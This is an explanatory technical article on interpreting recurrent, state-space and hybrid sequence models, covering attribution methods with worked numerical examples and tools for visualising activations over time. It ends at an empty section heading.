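# Interpreting recurrent and sequential models: how activations change over time, and which earlier inputs drive a prediction

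## How sequence models carry information forward, and why this makes them hard to explain

A sequence model reads ordered inputs, like the words of a sentence or sensor readings, and predicts something from what it has read so far, such as the next word, the sentiment of a review, or the chance that a pump will fail. Language models, the best-known kind, read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

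A prediction can depend on an input from many steps earlier, so the model must carry information forward. A recurrent model compresses all the input so far into a fixed-size vector, which it updates at each step. A transformer keeps a separate record for every past token and reads from all of them at each step. Many language models released in 2025 and 2026 use both methods, in different layers.

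Interpretability researchers want to know how a sequence model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) change as it processes the input, and which earlier inputs drove a particular prediction. Both depend on how the model carries information forward.

### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

The simplest recurrent network has a hidden state $h_t$, a vector with a fixed number of entries. At step $t$ the network reads an input, which it represents as a vector $x_t$, and computes a new state from that vector and the old state:

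$$h_t = \tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + b)$$

Training sets the matrices $U$ and $W$ and the vector $b$, which then stay the same at every step. The function tanh keeps each entry between −1 and 1. To classify a text, the network multiplies its last state $h_T$ by one more matrix to get a score for each class, called a logit, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Since the output depends on the text only through $h_T$, a word fifty steps before the end can affect the prediction only through the information about it that remains in the state after fifty updates.

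Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997, largely because training signals shrink on their way back through a plain recurrent network. The LSTM adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that scales how much of something passes. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, set out the equations. They become shorter if $z_t$ stands for the input $x_t$ and the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ joined into one long vector:

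$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f z_t + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i z_t + b_i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o z_t + b_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g z_t + b_g)\\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}\\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\sigma$ maps a number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state stays. The vector $g_t$ is the candidate new content, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it the network adds to the cell state. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes into $h_t$, the part available to the next step's gates and the output layer.

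If the cell starts at zero, applying the fifth line repeatedly gives

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Big)\odot i_t \odot g_t$$

Each word adds a term, and every later forget gate shrinks it. A forget gate that stays at 0.9 for fifty steps leaves about 0.5% of the original term; one that stays at 0.99 leaves about 61%. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) notes that the product of these gates falls exponentially with distance unless they stay at one. Because $i_t$, $g_t$ and every $f_k$ each depend on the hidden state from the step before, and therefore on all the words up to that step, a term of the sum can't be treated as the contribution of one word.

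### State-space models

A state-space model is a recurrent model with a simpler update. In Mamba, the main example, the central layer computes the following, in the notation of Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

$A_t$ determines how much of the old state survives, $B_t$ how the layer writes the new input into the state, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out as $y_t$. There is no tanh between one state and the next. Once the three coefficients have their values, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

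$$y_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} C_t\,A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1}\,B_s\,x_s$$

However, the coefficients themselves depend on the input, so the layer can write one token strongly and nearly skip the next. This is what "selective" means in "selective state-space model". Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* that Mamba uses a single gate value to control both writing and forgetting, so when the layer writes more of the new input, it keeps less of the old state.

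### Softmax attention and linear attention

A transformer layer does without a running summary. For each token it computes a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$, stores both, and never overwrites them. To produce an output at position $t$ it computes a query $q_t$, compares it with every stored key, and averages the values accordingly:

$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt d)}, \qquad y_t = \sum_{s\le t} a_{ts}\,v_s$$

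Here $d$ is the length of a key, and the weights $a_{ts}$ are positive and sum to one. Each token adds one entry to the store, which increases the computation needed for every later prediction, so the total computation for a text grows with the square of its length.

An entry in this store can hold information about more than one token. Models stack dozens of layers, and each layer takes the output of the layer below as its $x_s$, so an entry describes one token by itself only in the first layer. In "She sat down on the river bank", the entry for "bank" in a higher layer can already contain information about "river", so a large weight on "bank" may be due in large part to the earlier word.

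Linear attention leaves out the exponential and the normalisation. The output is then $\sum_s (q_t\cdot k_s)\,v_s$, and the layer no longer needs the individual keys and values to compute it. It can keep a single matrix $S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$ and read out $y_t = S_t^\top q_t$. That matrix is a recurrent state of fixed size. Gated DeltaNet, the variant in Alibaba's Qwen models, adds two gates. The Qwen team, in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), writes its update as

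$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

The gate $\alpha_t$ decays the whole state. The term with $\beta_t$ removes part of any value the state already associates with the key $k_t$, then writes the new value. A repeated key therefore updates the old association, whereas plain linear attention would add a second one. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Moonshot AI's Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate decay rate for each key dimension, while Gated DeltaNet uses one rate for the whole matrix.

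According to the dimensions on Qwen's model card, each Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5-9B carries forward 32 state matrices of 128 by 128 entries. That is 524,288 numbers however long the text is, plus a small window of recent inputs for a short convolution. Each softmax-attention layer instead stores 2,048 numbers per token, so its store is the same size as the DeltaNet matrices at 256 tokens and 1,024 times as large at the model's native limit of 262,144 tokens.

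### Why the predictions are hard to explain

A recurrent model mixes many inputs into one state. After reading "The plot drags but the acting is superb", a recurrent classifier predicts from a single vector. If one entry of that vector is 0.6, it could be 0.9 from "superb" minus 0.3 from "drags", or 0.4 and 0.2 from two other words. Working back through the updates only partly helps. A plain recurrent network passes the running total through tanh at every step, so a word's effect depends on how large the total already was, and there is no unique way to divide the result among the words.

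The same word can also have opposite effects after different histories. Du and colleagues use the sentence "I do not dislike cabin cruisers." A single score for "dislike" cannot express both its negative effect alone and the positive effect of "not dislike". In an LSTM, the candidate content $g_t$ at "dislike" depends on $h_{t-1}$, which already holds some information about "not". A Mamba layer instead determines what to write at each token only from its input $x_t$. For "not" to change what the layer writes at "dislike", $x_t$ must already contain information about "not", either from a lower layer or from the short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens before the update.

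Gates create a more awkward problem, because an input can act by changing what the model keeps. Suppose a cell with one entry reads "The food was terrible but the view was superb". "Terrible" writes −0.8. "But" writes nothing and sets the forget gate to 0.25, which leaves −0.2. "Superb" adds 0.9, so the cell ends at 0.7. Without "but", and with the forget gate always at one, it would have ended at 0.1. "But" therefore raised the result by 0.6 without adding any content of its own, and it is unclear whether to give it credit or to assign less blame to "terrible". *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* defends a convention that gives the gate no share, on the ground that gates control the flow of information but are not themselves information. "But" then scores zero despite its effect on the result. Mamba has the same difficulty. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues show that because $A_t$, $B_t$ and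 $C_t$ depend on the input, a standard way of dividing up the output score produces shares that don't add up to that score.

A state of fixed size must also discard information. Suppose an email lists three hundred names with a phone number for each, and the reader then asks for one person's number. A linear-attention head with keys of length 128 can hold at most 128 keys at right angles to each other. Beyond that, some keys overlap, and reading out one person's number also returns part of another's. Bouhadjar and colleagues compared small models on synthetic sequences and concluded that softmax attention still performs better because its memory grows with the sequence. Discarding information makes a prediction harder to explain. If a name has no influence on the answer, the final state doesn't show whether the model never stored it or stored it and erased it two hundred tokens later.

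Finally, one unit (a single entry of the state) can mean different things at different steps. In "The dogs near the fence bark", an LSTM could use a cell to record that the subject is plural, clear it at "bark", and then use the same cell to mark an open quotation. Even while the cell's content stays constant, the output gate can expose it at one step and hide it at the next. In a plain recurrent network, the matrix $U$ mixes all the units at every step, so information can move from one unit to others without any new input about it. These possibilities follow from the equations, but how often trained models use them has to be measured. They are one reason why *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a tool for debugging recurrent networks, looks for patterns across sequences of hidden states.

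### Recurrence in the language models of 2025 and 2026

In 2019 *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* still described the LSTM as the best-performing technique in speech and language processing, but transformers, introduced in 2017, soon replaced it. For some years the problems of explaining recurrent models seemed outdated, but recurrence returned because softmax attention takes a lot of computation on long texts. Developers found that they could build hybrid models, which replace most of the softmax attention with recurrent layers and keep a few softmax layers for exact retrieval.

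Qwen's model card describes Qwen3.5-9B as eight repetitions of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. Soule and Bergmann, in *IBM Granite 4.0*, give a ratio of nine layers of Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, to one transformer block, which matches the 36 and 4 listed on IBM's *Granite-4.0-H-Tiny* model card. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that about 8% of all layers are attention layers, with the rest split evenly between Mamba-2 layers and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The 8B and 56B models therefore have between five and six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives the layer counts for Moonshot's Kimi Linear, and the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives those for its successor, Kimi K3, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

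| Model | Recurrent layers | Softmax-attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 (Gated DeltaNet) | 8 |
| Granite 4.0-H Micro, Tiny and Small | 36 (Mamba-2) | 4 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 24 (Mamba-2) | 4 |
| Nemotron-H-56B | 54 (Mamba-2) | 10 |
| Kimi Linear | 20 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 24 |

The design has reached the largest open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi's announcement. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models with only a small number of attention layers.

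Developers report that hybrid models use less memory and, in some cases, perform better. Soule and Bergmann claim that Granite 4.0-H can need over 70% less memory than conventional transformers for long inputs and many simultaneous sessions, but they acknowledge that transformers are still better at learning from examples in the prompt. The Qwen team trained three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model and found that the Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat the all-attention version on eight of nine benchmarks, averaging 53.8 against 49.9. The team notes that the comparison does not isolate which component made the difference. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the team behind the Mellum 2 language models tried hybrids patterned on Qwen's but rejected them because every variant was markedly slower on short inputs and outputs. They attribute much of the slowdown to immature software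 and expect the gap to shrink.

A hybrid combines the difficulties of explaining both designs. Its softmax layers keep an entry for each token, but recurrent layers have already processed those entries, and Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) find in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that the recurrent layers also help determine which entry a softmax layer retrieves. The newest hybrids add a selection step. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on November 4, 2026, replace full attention with sparse attention, in which a small scoring component first picks the parts of the text that the layer will read. A token outside that selection gets no weight in the layer, but it can still affect the prediction through the recurrent state.

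## Fixing the question before choosing a method

An attribution scores each earlier input for its influence on one chosen output. Two attributions of the same prediction can disagree without either being wrong, because "influence" can mean the effect of removing an input, its share of the final score, or how strongly the output responds to small changes in it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed 105 works and concluded that every such method depends on choices like these, so studies should report them.

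*DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for language models that write out their reasoning, starts from a fully stated question. It keeps a stored response fixed, masks chosen prompt tokens, and measures how much the model's score for a chosen part of the response changes. It then divides that change among the masked tokens. Finding out what the model would have written without those tokens would require a different calculation.

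### The output

A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities using only the differences between them. The logit of the chosen token is the simplest output to explain, but explaining it can credit inputs that don't affect the probabilities. If "France" raises every logit by 2, including that of "Paris", it gets a large score although no probability changes. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports an extreme case in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, where the raw logit of the target token is around −100. A method that divides this number among the inputs mostly divides up a meaningless offset, and its rankings scored 6% on a faithfulness test where chance gives about 50%. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary removes the offset.

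A difference of two logits also removes it, and narrows the question to why the model preferred "Paris" to "London". This works well when there is an obvious alternative, but a word that supports both cities equally, as "capital" may, scores zero.

People usually act on the probability, but it flattens near 0 and 1. In a two-class model, raising the logit difference from 5 to 7 moves the probability from 99.3% to 99.9%, while raising it from −1 to 1 moves it from 27% to 73%. An input that adds evidence to an already confident prediction therefore gets a tiny score.

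The choice of output also affects how the inputs rank. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) used integrated gradients to explain a language model's answers to 120 short factual questions, varying only the output being explained. The rankings of prompt tokens for the logit and the probability had a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. For the probability and its logarithm the correlation was only 0.47, even though the two always rise and fall together. They differ because integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path of inputs, and the probability gives more weight than its logarithm does to the parts of the path where the token is already likely.

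When no single token is of interest, one can explain the change in the whole predicted distribution. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) offers this option, along with explaining the logit of one token or the model's confidence. But a distance between two distributions has no sign, so it doesn't show whether an input supported or opposed the answer.

For forecasts, one can also explain the error. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) explains the negative squared error, so a positive score means that keeping a reading made the forecast more accurate. A reading that moved the forecast a long way in the wrong direction scores negative. These scores can be calculated only once the true value is known.

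### A worked example of the kinds of influence

Consider a recurrent model whose state is a single number:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

The inputs are 2, 1 and 3. The second input also sets the gate on the old state, $a_2 = 1 - 0.5x_2$, while $a_3$ is always 0.9. Since $x_2 = 1$, the gate $a_2$ is 0.5, and the states are

$$h_1 = 2, \qquad h_2 = 0.5\cdot 2 + 1 = 2, \qquad h_3 = 0.9\cdot 2 + 3 = 4.8$$

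The second input adds 1 to the state but also halves the 2 that was already there, so the state stays at 2. Written as a function of the inputs, the output is

$$h_3 = 0.9x_1 + 0.9x_2 - 0.45x_1x_2 + x_3$$

The methods below disagree only about how to treat the product $x_1x_2$.

**Shares with the gates held fixed.** If the gates keep the values they had in this run, the output is a weighted sum. The first input contributes $0.9 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 2 = 0.9$, the second $0.9 \cdot 1 = 0.9$, and the third 3, for a total of 4.8. These shares measure how much each input added to the final state, but the second input's share doesn't include its effect of erasing half of the first.

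**Effect of removal.** We set one input to zero and rerun the model, recomputing the gates. Without the first input, the output is $0.9 \cdot 1 + 3 = 3.9$, a drop of 0.9. Without the second, $a_2$ rises to 1 and the output is $0.9 \cdot 2 + 3 = 4.8$, so the drop is 0. Without the third, the output is 1.8, a drop of 3. A nonzero drop means the output would have been different without that input. The drops add up to only 3.9, less than the full output of 4.8, because each removal leaves the other inputs in place.

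**Local sensitivity.** The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly:

$$\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial x_1} = 0.9 - 0.45x_2 = 0.45, \qquad \frac{\partial h_3}{\partial x_2} = 0.9 - 0.45x_1 = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial h_3}{\partial x_3} = 1$$

Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0.9, 0 and 3. These products estimate the effect of removing each input by assuming that the gradient stays the same as that input goes to zero. Here the estimates are exact because the output is linear in each input while the other two stay fixed. With a tanh in the update, they would no longer be exact.

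Without the multiplication, a gradient is a poor measure of how much an input contributed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts capital from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. Capital is far more sensitive to the second investment, but someone who invests 20,000 in the first and 1,000 in the second gets 21,000 from the first and 10,000 from the second. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found the same limitation in a regression example, where plain gradients gave scores close to one throughout for inputs with linear effects.

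**Shapley value.** The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. One starts with every input at its reference value, here zero, restores the inputs one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. The Shapley value of an input is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

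Here $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ have their real values, and $P_i^{\pi}$ contains the inputs that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. If the first input comes before the second, it adds 1.8 and the second adds 0. If the second comes before the first, each adds 0.9. Each case covers half of the six orders, so the first input scores $(1.8 + 0.9)/2 = 1.35$ and the second $(0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45$. The third adds 3 in every order.

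**Integrated gradients.** This method moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the reference $x'$ to their real values and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

From a zero reference, the first input scores $2\int_0^1(0.9 - 0.45\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1.35$, the second $1\int_0^1(0.9 - 0.9\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.45$, and the third 3.

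| Calculation | First input | Second input | Third input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, gates held fixed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Removal | 0.9 | 0 | 3 | 3.9 |
| Gradient times input | 0.9 | 0 | 3 | 3.9 |
| Shapley value | 1.35 | 0.45 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.35 | 0.45 | 3 | 4.8 |

The Shapley value and integrated gradients both account for the whole output, and both assign half of the −0.9 from the product to each of its two inputs. Their attributions can differ for other functions. For $x_1^2x_2$ with both inputs at 1, integrated gradients assigns two thirds to the first input, while the Shapley value assigns half to each.

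Removing an input directly tests whether an alarm would have gone off without a certain reading, so the second input's score of 0 is right for that question. The score is unhelpful to someone who has to account for the full 4.8, because it hides two effects that happened to cancel. If the first input were 4, removing the second would raise the output from 5.7 to 6.6, so the second input's removal score would be −0.9, although its share with the gates held fixed would still be 0.9.

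Besides gates, one can also hold fixed which sub-networks a model uses. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token to a few of many sub-networks. The scores should add up to the difference in output between the real input and the reference. With 200 steps along the path, their sum missed this difference by a median of 47% when routing was recomputed at every step, and 17% when it was fixed to the real input's routing. With fixed routing, however, the scores leave out any influence an input has by changing which sub-networks the model uses.

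### Reference input, unit and sign

All the scores above compare the inputs with zero. If we compare them instead with an ordinary sequence of 1, 1, 1, the reference output is 2.35 and the Shapley values become 0.45, 0 and 2. The second value is zero because that input equals its reference. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example with $f = x_1x_2$ at (1, 1). Each input gets half the credit when the reference is (0, 0), but the second gets all of it when the reference is (1, 0).

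Replacing an input with zero is convenient, but in many series zero is a meaningful reading. A heart rate of zero, for example, means the heart has stopped. Zhao and colleagues use each feature's average in the training data, which is usually closer to a normal value, though the average of a yes/no input is a value that never occurs. Drawing replacements from real data avoids this problem but requires many more model runs. In text, choosing a specific replacement word often makes the question clearest. Replacing "superb" with "decent" tests how much the strength of the praise matters, and using "awful" instead tests the effect of changing praise to criticism.

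The unit being scored also has to match the question. Token scores can locate a negation, but a single token is often too small to express a claim, so sentences are a better unit for finding which statement in a document led to an answer. In a conversation, the natural unit may be a whole turn. For time series, scoring each feature at each time step shows when a feature mattered. In Zhao and colleagues' weather data, with 14 features over 24 hours, this means 336 scores instead of 14.

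Scores for small units don't generally add up to the score for the larger unit. Suppose an alarm goes off only if pressure is high at both 9:00 and 10:00 and temperature is high at 10:00. If the three readings are scored separately, each gets a Shapley value of one third, so pressure gets two thirds in total. But if pressure and temperature are scored as whole features, they get half each. To answer a question about features, one should remove whole features from the start.

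Signed scores separate inputs that support a prediction from those that oppose it, which is usually what people want to know. Unsigned scores suit a search for everything the model reacts to. In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) tested a model that predicts death from hospital records by masking the 10% of readings that integrated gradients ranked highest. The model kept 85.5% of its predictions when they ranked readings by signed score, but 97.4% when they ranked by absolute size, because some masked readings raised the predicted risk and others lowered it, so their effects cancelled. Signed scores can also cancel when averaged over many examples. An input that raises half the forecasts and lowers the other half can have an average signed score of zero, so a summary of a model's overall behaviour should usually average absolute values.

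### Direct and mediated effects

In time series, earlier inputs often influence later ones. Suppose a model forecasts Wednesday's river level from Tuesday's reading alone. Monday's level still has a mediated effect on the forecast, because if the river had been higher on Monday, it would probably have been higher on Tuesday, and the forecast would have been higher too. The direct effect is how much the forecast changes when Monday's reading changes and Tuesday's stays the same, which is zero in this model.

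An effect that passes through the hidden state still counts as direct. In the worked example, the first input affects $h_3$ only through $h_1$ and $h_2$, but this effect doesn't require any other input to change.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint from July, argues that common methods confuse direct effects with mediated ones. It tests them on three models that make a forecast from two successive readings:

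$$\begin{aligned}
f_1 &= \beta x_2\\
f_2 &= \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1\\
f_3 &= \beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1)
\end{aligned}$$

For $f_1$ and $f_2$, the second reading equals $\delta x_1$ plus random noise. The first reading affects $f_1$ only through the second reading, but it affects $f_2$ directly. For $f_3$, there is no noise, so $x_2$ always equals $\delta x_1$. The bracket is then always zero, and $f_3$ gives the same forecast as $f_1$ on every input that occurs.

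The preprint sets two conditions for a good method. On-manifold evaluation requires scores to depend only on the model's behaviour on inputs that can occur, so $f_1$ and $f_3$ must get the same scores. Conditional separation requires a score of zero for any input that adds no information about the forecast once the other inputs are given. The preprint concludes that $x_1$ should score zero under $f_1$ and $f_3$, and above zero under $f_2$. It reports these scores for $x_1$:

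| Method | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain gradient; SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients; temporal version | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| WinIT; FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These results support a narrower claim than the preprint's. KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP, which estimate Shapley values, and all four gradient methods separate $f_1$ from $f_2$ correctly and fail only on $f_3$. Of the methods that give $x_1$ a score under $f_1$, ShapTime is far off, but TS-MULE fails by only 0.01. The preprint counts the same 0.01 as a success for Dynamask under $f_2$, so whether TS-MULE fails depends on the threshold. WinIT and FIT, which replace a removed reading with one that fits the rest of the series,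 miss the real direct effect in $f_2$ and so do no better than a method that always returned zero.

A formula in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) explains the pattern. The paper distinguishes the interventional Shapley value, which fills in missing inputs without regard to the remaining inputs, from the observational one, which fills in values that fit them. For a linear model, the interventional Shapley value of an input is its weight times its distance from its mean. The weight of $x_1$ is 0 in $f_1$, $\gamma$ in $f_2$ and $-\gamma\delta$ in $f_3$. The plain-gradient scores of 0.50 and 0.25 imply that $\gamma$ and $\delta$ both have size 0.5, so the Shapley score under $f_3$ should be half the score under $f_2$, and it roughly is.

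The preprint's proof that Shapley methods fail on $f_1$ relies on a different quantity, the shift in the expected forecast when one learns only $x_1$. That shift is above zero for $f_1$, and it enters the observational Shapley value. If both readings average zero, learning $x_1$ first moves the expected forecast by $\beta\delta x_1$, and learning it after $x_2$ does not move it, so $x_1$ gets $\beta\delta x_1/2$. But the interventional Shapley value is zero, and so is KernelSHAP's score in the preprint's table.

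### Should behaviour on impossible inputs count?

Whether the scores under $f_3$ are mistakes depends on what one wants to explain. If the goal is to explain what the network computes, the scores should reflect the difference between $f_1$ and $f_3$, because $f_3$ reads $x_1$. With $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = \delta = 0.5$, and readings of 4 and 2, both models forecast 2. If the first reading is lost and arrives as 0, $f_1$ still forecasts 2 but $f_3$ forecasts 3, a difference that an engineer planning for sensor failures would want to know about.

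Applying conditional separation to $f_3$'s data is also a problem, because $x_2$ is always $\delta x_1$. Each reading determines the other, so neither adds information once the other is known. The condition therefore requires a score of zero for both inputs, although the forecast varies with them. Even the statement that $f_1$ uses $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$ depends on what would happen if one changed without the other, which never occurs in this data.

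However, a model's behaviour on impossible inputs can mislead. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that when the data lie on a line like this one, interventional Shapley values can be uninformative about the model's behaviour on the data, because changing the function off the line can produce whatever scores someone wants. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) examines deliberate abuse of this kind, using a credit model altered to favour men. The model's behaviour on impossible inputs is designed to hide the bias from SHAP and LIME, two popular attribution methods. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats real applicants therefore has good reason to insist on inputs that can occur.

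Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational scores should depend on the application, and they test this on two cases. For a model of loan defaults, they took each applicant's highest-scoring features and set them to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked features by interventional scores, since observational scores also give credit to features that the model doesn't use. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Biologists would use such a model to find the genes that affect the response, and the observational scores recovered more of the 40.

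Both versions have practical drawbacks. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the observational version needs an additional model of how the inputs depend on each other, while the interventional version runs the model on inputs unlike any in its training data. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives teenage grandmothers as an example of such impossible inputs, and notes that users and regulators may still want to know how a deployed model handles them.

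The interventional version is the better default for finding out which earlier inputs a sequence model used, because it gives zero to any input the model ignores, even one closely related to the others. A high score still needs a second test that holds the other inputs fixed and replaces this one with a value consistent with them. Under $f_3$, the only value of $x_1$ consistent with $x_2$ is the original one, so the effect disappears. The high score there came from combinations of inputs that don't occur in the data.

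## Examining activations as they change over time

An attribution gives each input one score but doesn't show what happened between that input and the output. To see this, researchers can record the model's activations at every step and study how they change. They started by plotting the activations of single units, later analysed the whole state vector, and now mostly study features learned from the activations of language models.

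### Plotting single units

The simplest procedure is to pick one unit, run the model over a text, and colour each character by the unit's value at that step. Karpathy, Johnson and Li did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) for LSTMs that predicted the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux kernel's source code. They coloured the text by $\tanh(c_t)$ for one entry of the cell state, from red at −1 to blue at +1.

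Some cells had an obvious meaning. One tracked the position in the line, starting high and falling with every character until the next newline. Others turned on inside quotation marks, comments, or the brackets after an "if", and another grew stronger as the code was indented more deeply. The quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training never passed an error signal back more than 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell learned from shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones.

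They also counted how often each gate was above 0.9 or below 0.1. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and the paper calls their cells nearly perfect integrators. But a forget gate above 0.9 doesn't guarantee a long memory, because a gate at 0.9 keeps almost none of a value after fifty steps. To keep half of a value for 230 characters, the gate has to average about 0.997, unless the cell keeps rewriting the value. The networks' predictions are better evidence of long memory. On *War and Peace*, the best recurrent network had a test loss of 1.077, against 1.195 for a model that used only the previous 20 characters, and the LSTM did better on special characters that depend on distant context.

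Plots like these are easy to overinterpret because, among hundreds of cells, a few will match some pattern in a short passage by chance. A cell's proposed meaning therefore needs to be tested on new text. For a quote cell, one can count how often its value correctly indicates whether a character is inside quotation marks.

*LSTMVis* (2016) is an interactive tool that starts from a phrase the user selects. It finds the units that are active throughout the phrase and searches for other passages with a similar activation pattern. Annotations such as parts of speech then show what the matches have in common. If the user selects a noun phrase and most of the matches are also noun phrases, those units together may detect noun phrases. The developers tried the tool on nested structures, phrase structure and chord progressions in music, and found cell states easier to work with than hidden states.

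Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, present a tool called RNNVis, which scores each unit by its response to a word. The response is the change in the hidden state, $\Delta h_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. Because this change depends on the preceding text as well as on the word, they use its average over the places where the word $w$ occurs:

$$s_i(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta h_{t,i}\,\big|\,x_t = w\big]$$

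RNNVis then groups units and words jointly and shows each group of units beside the words that affect it most. Ming and colleagues found that a single word generally changes almost every unit, and that one unit can respond strongly to many words. This may be why researchers find so few units with one clear meaning.

The average hides the effect of context. Suppose "dislike" lowers a unit's value by 0.6 in nine cases out of ten and raises it by 0.4 in the tenth, where it follows "not". The unit's expected response to "dislike" is −0.5, which matches neither case. The response is also a net change, so it doesn't separate what a word adds to the state from what it erases. In the previous section's worked example, the second input added 1 to the state and erased 1, so the response to it is zero.

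### Clustering the state

If most units have no clear meaning on their own, studying the whole vector makes sense. DeepSeer, the debugging tool mentioned earlier, groups similar hidden states and displays the network as a finite-state machine, a small set of states with rules for moving between them. Researchers have extracted such machines, also called automata, from recurrent networks since the 1990s.

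Suppose a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s is odd. A researcher can record the hidden state after every symbol of many strings, cluster these vectors, and note how each symbol moves the network between clusters. If the network has learned the task well, two clusters may be enough. A 1 moves the network to the other cluster, and a 0 leaves it where it is. These transitions completely explain the task and show that every 1 in the string mattered equally.

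However, the machine describes the network only as well as the clusters do. Two vectors in the same cluster can lead to different predictions ten steps later if they lie on opposite sides of a boundary that the clustering missed. The network's state may also drift to a point between the two clusters after 200 ones, so that the network starts to make mistakes while the extracted machine still gives correct answers. The machine therefore needs checking against the network on longer strings than those used to build it.

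State-regularised networks avoid part of this problem by building the clusters into the model. After each ordinary update, which gives a vector $u_t$, the network compares $u_t$ with a small number of learned vectors $m_1, \dots, m_k$ and replaces it with a weighted average of them:

$$h_t = \sum_i \alpha_i m_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_t\cdot m_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_t\cdot m_j/\tau)}$$

When the temperature $\tau$ is low, nearly all the weight goes to one vector, so the state is almost discrete. But the method requires training a new network, so it doesn't help explain a model that is already in use.

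Discrete states also suit some tasks better than others. A network that judges whether a review is positive has to track how positive the text has been so far, which is a matter of degree. Clustering the hidden states would divide this scale into arbitrary bins, and a mildly positive word might move the hidden state within a bin without changing the machine's state.

### Fixed points and the line attractor

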